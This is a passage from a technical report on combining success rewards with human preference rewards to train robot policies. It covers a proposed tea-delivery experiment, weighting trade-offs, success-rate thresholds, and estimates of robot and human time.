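Real training can differ from this in several ways. Reinforcement learning on success can eliminate most of a policy's ways of doing a task, so the developer may need to save successful attempts from throughout the first stage for people to compare. If people compare only successes, the reward model's scores for failures are also guesses. A reward model that learns from successful deliveries that slower is better might give its highest score to a robot that never lifts the cup.

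Using comparisons before task rewards also has drawbacks. People would have to compare many failed attempts, and later training on a success reward with a discount or time limit could undo a preference for slow, careful movement.

An experiment could settle much of this with one generalist policy, fine-tuned on demonstrations of the tea task, and five ways of training it further:

1. Reinforcement learning on success alone.
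2. Success, then human comparisons between successful attempts.
3. Human comparisons, then success.
4. Both signals at once.
5. Success, then imitation of the attempts people preferred.

Every version would get the same number of robot attempts, and the four that use human judgments would get the same number of comparisons. The last version would test whether the rejected attempts add anything. The researchers would measure the success rate, the amount of tea spilled in successful deliveries, and how often people prefer each policy when they don't know which one they are watching. Detecting a drop in success from 95% to 90% with 80% power would take about 435 trials per policy, or about 11 hours at 90 seconds per trial. The researchers would also need to train each version several times.

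### Adding the two scores together

Training on both signals at once can prevent a robot from finding a bad way to succeed. *CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026) describes a simulated robot that learned to drive in a nail with the handle of a hammer, because its reward depended only on the nail's position. *CoRe* combines a reward that a language model wrote as code with one learned from a vision-language model's comparisons of short videos. It limits each reward to the range from −0.5 to 0.5 and adds them.

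Across seven rigid-object tasks, the combined reward produced an average success rate of 99.0%, compared with 83.4% for the written reward alone and 59.0% for the learned reward alone. Combining the two helped because they were weak on different tasks. The comparisons also helped to choose the written reward, since the software kept the candidate that matched them most often. The policies started from scratch, as in SPEAR, and no person compared any videos.

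Human comparisons went into a joint reward in a simpler setting, a simulated vehicle that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, fitted a reward model to 350 comparisons and trained the policy on

task reward + λ × learned human reward

With λ = 0.2, success rose from 67.5% to 77.5%, but a larger λ didn't always bring the policy closer to what people wanted. When the reward model was trained on the comparisons alone, doubling λ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered the policy's win rate in blind comparisons from 33% to 23%. When training also discouraged large or rapidly changing rewards, the same increase raised the win rate from 68% to 82%. Giving the learned reward more weight amplifies its errors as well as what it got right. Only three people judged the blind comparisons.

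The weight also decides which successes the robot prefers. Suppose a successful delivery earns 1 minus 0.005 for every second it takes, and a failure earns 0. A preference score between 0 and 1 measures gentleness, and the software multiplies it by a weight w before adding it:

| Attempt | Task reward | Preference score | Total, w = 0.1 | Total, w = 0.5 | Total, w = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, rough delivery in 20 seconds | 0.90 | 0.2 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.70 |
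| Slow, gentle delivery in 50 seconds | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.83 | 1.15 | 3.95 |
| Holds the cup level but never puts it down | 0 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 4.00 |

The fast delivery has the highest total when w is below 0.25, and the gentle one does when w is between 0.25 and 3.75. Above 3.75, a robot that doesn't deliver the tea at all has the highest total. *Assistax* (2025), a simulated benchmark for robots that assist people, deals with this by fixing the budget for its hand-written preferences about force, speed and repeated contact at 40% to 50% of the maximum reward per step.

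One safeguard is to count gentleness only when the attempt succeeds, as SmoothVLA's reward did with smoothness. A successful attempt could receive 1 plus its preference score, and a failed attempt would receive 0. The three attempts in the table would then receive 1.2, 1.8 and 0. But a gentler policy can still score higher while failing more often. A rough policy that succeeds 95% of the time averages 0.95 × 1.2 = 1.14, while a gentle one that succeeds 70% of the time averages 0.70 × 1.8 = 1.26.

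A threshold on the success rate itself rules this out:

maximize the average preference score of successful attempts, subject to a success rate of at least 95%

With a minimum success rate, the gentle policy is unacceptable until it succeeds often enough, and the developer doesn't need a weight to balance spills against failures. The method that SafeVLA used to limit danger could enforce this threshold during training. The developer still has to choose the threshold. Among policies that meet it, higher success rates don't count, so a policy that succeeds 95% of the time would rank above a slightly rougher one that succeeds 99.5% of the time.

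Torne and colleagues give the policy a separate score for each quality instead of a weighted sum, partly because they consider a single combined number easier to exploit. In one simulated test, the training data contained fast placements on a left peg and slow ones on a right peg, and the goal was a fast placement on the right peg. They report that the policy could combine qualities that never appeared together in its data.

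A preference-trained score can also help a policy learn without changing the goal. For example, Tan and colleagues trained their evaluator partly on preference labels but used its progress estimate only for potential-based shaping.

### Robot time and human work

The estimates below assume 90 seconds per attempt, including the reset, and one minute of video to watch.

| Combination | Robot time | Human work besides resets |
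|---|---|---|
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | At most 45 minutes for the one-stage task in Liang and colleagues; about 4 to 6 hours per real task in SPEAR, before manual resets and model queries | About 3.3 hours to watch 100 pairs, or none if software makes the comparisons |
| Success, then comparisons | The success training, plus up to 3.2 hours for 128 new attempts | About 2 hours to watch 61 pairs of successes |
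| Both at once | One training run for each weight tried | Comparisons throughout training, including many between failures |

With a general reward model, people don't have to compare new videos for each task, so the same human work serves many tasks. In the staged approach, the pairs could come from the last attempts in the success training, with no extra robot time, but only if enough of those attempts began from matching positions. A second stage that uses PPO would also need new attempts.

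Joint training can take the most robot time if the developer doesn't know the right weight. Testing five weights at 7.5 hours each would take 37.5 hours. All five runs can use the same human comparisons. An off-policy method can also reuse the robot's attempts by recalculating their rewards, but PPO has to collect new attempts for every weight.
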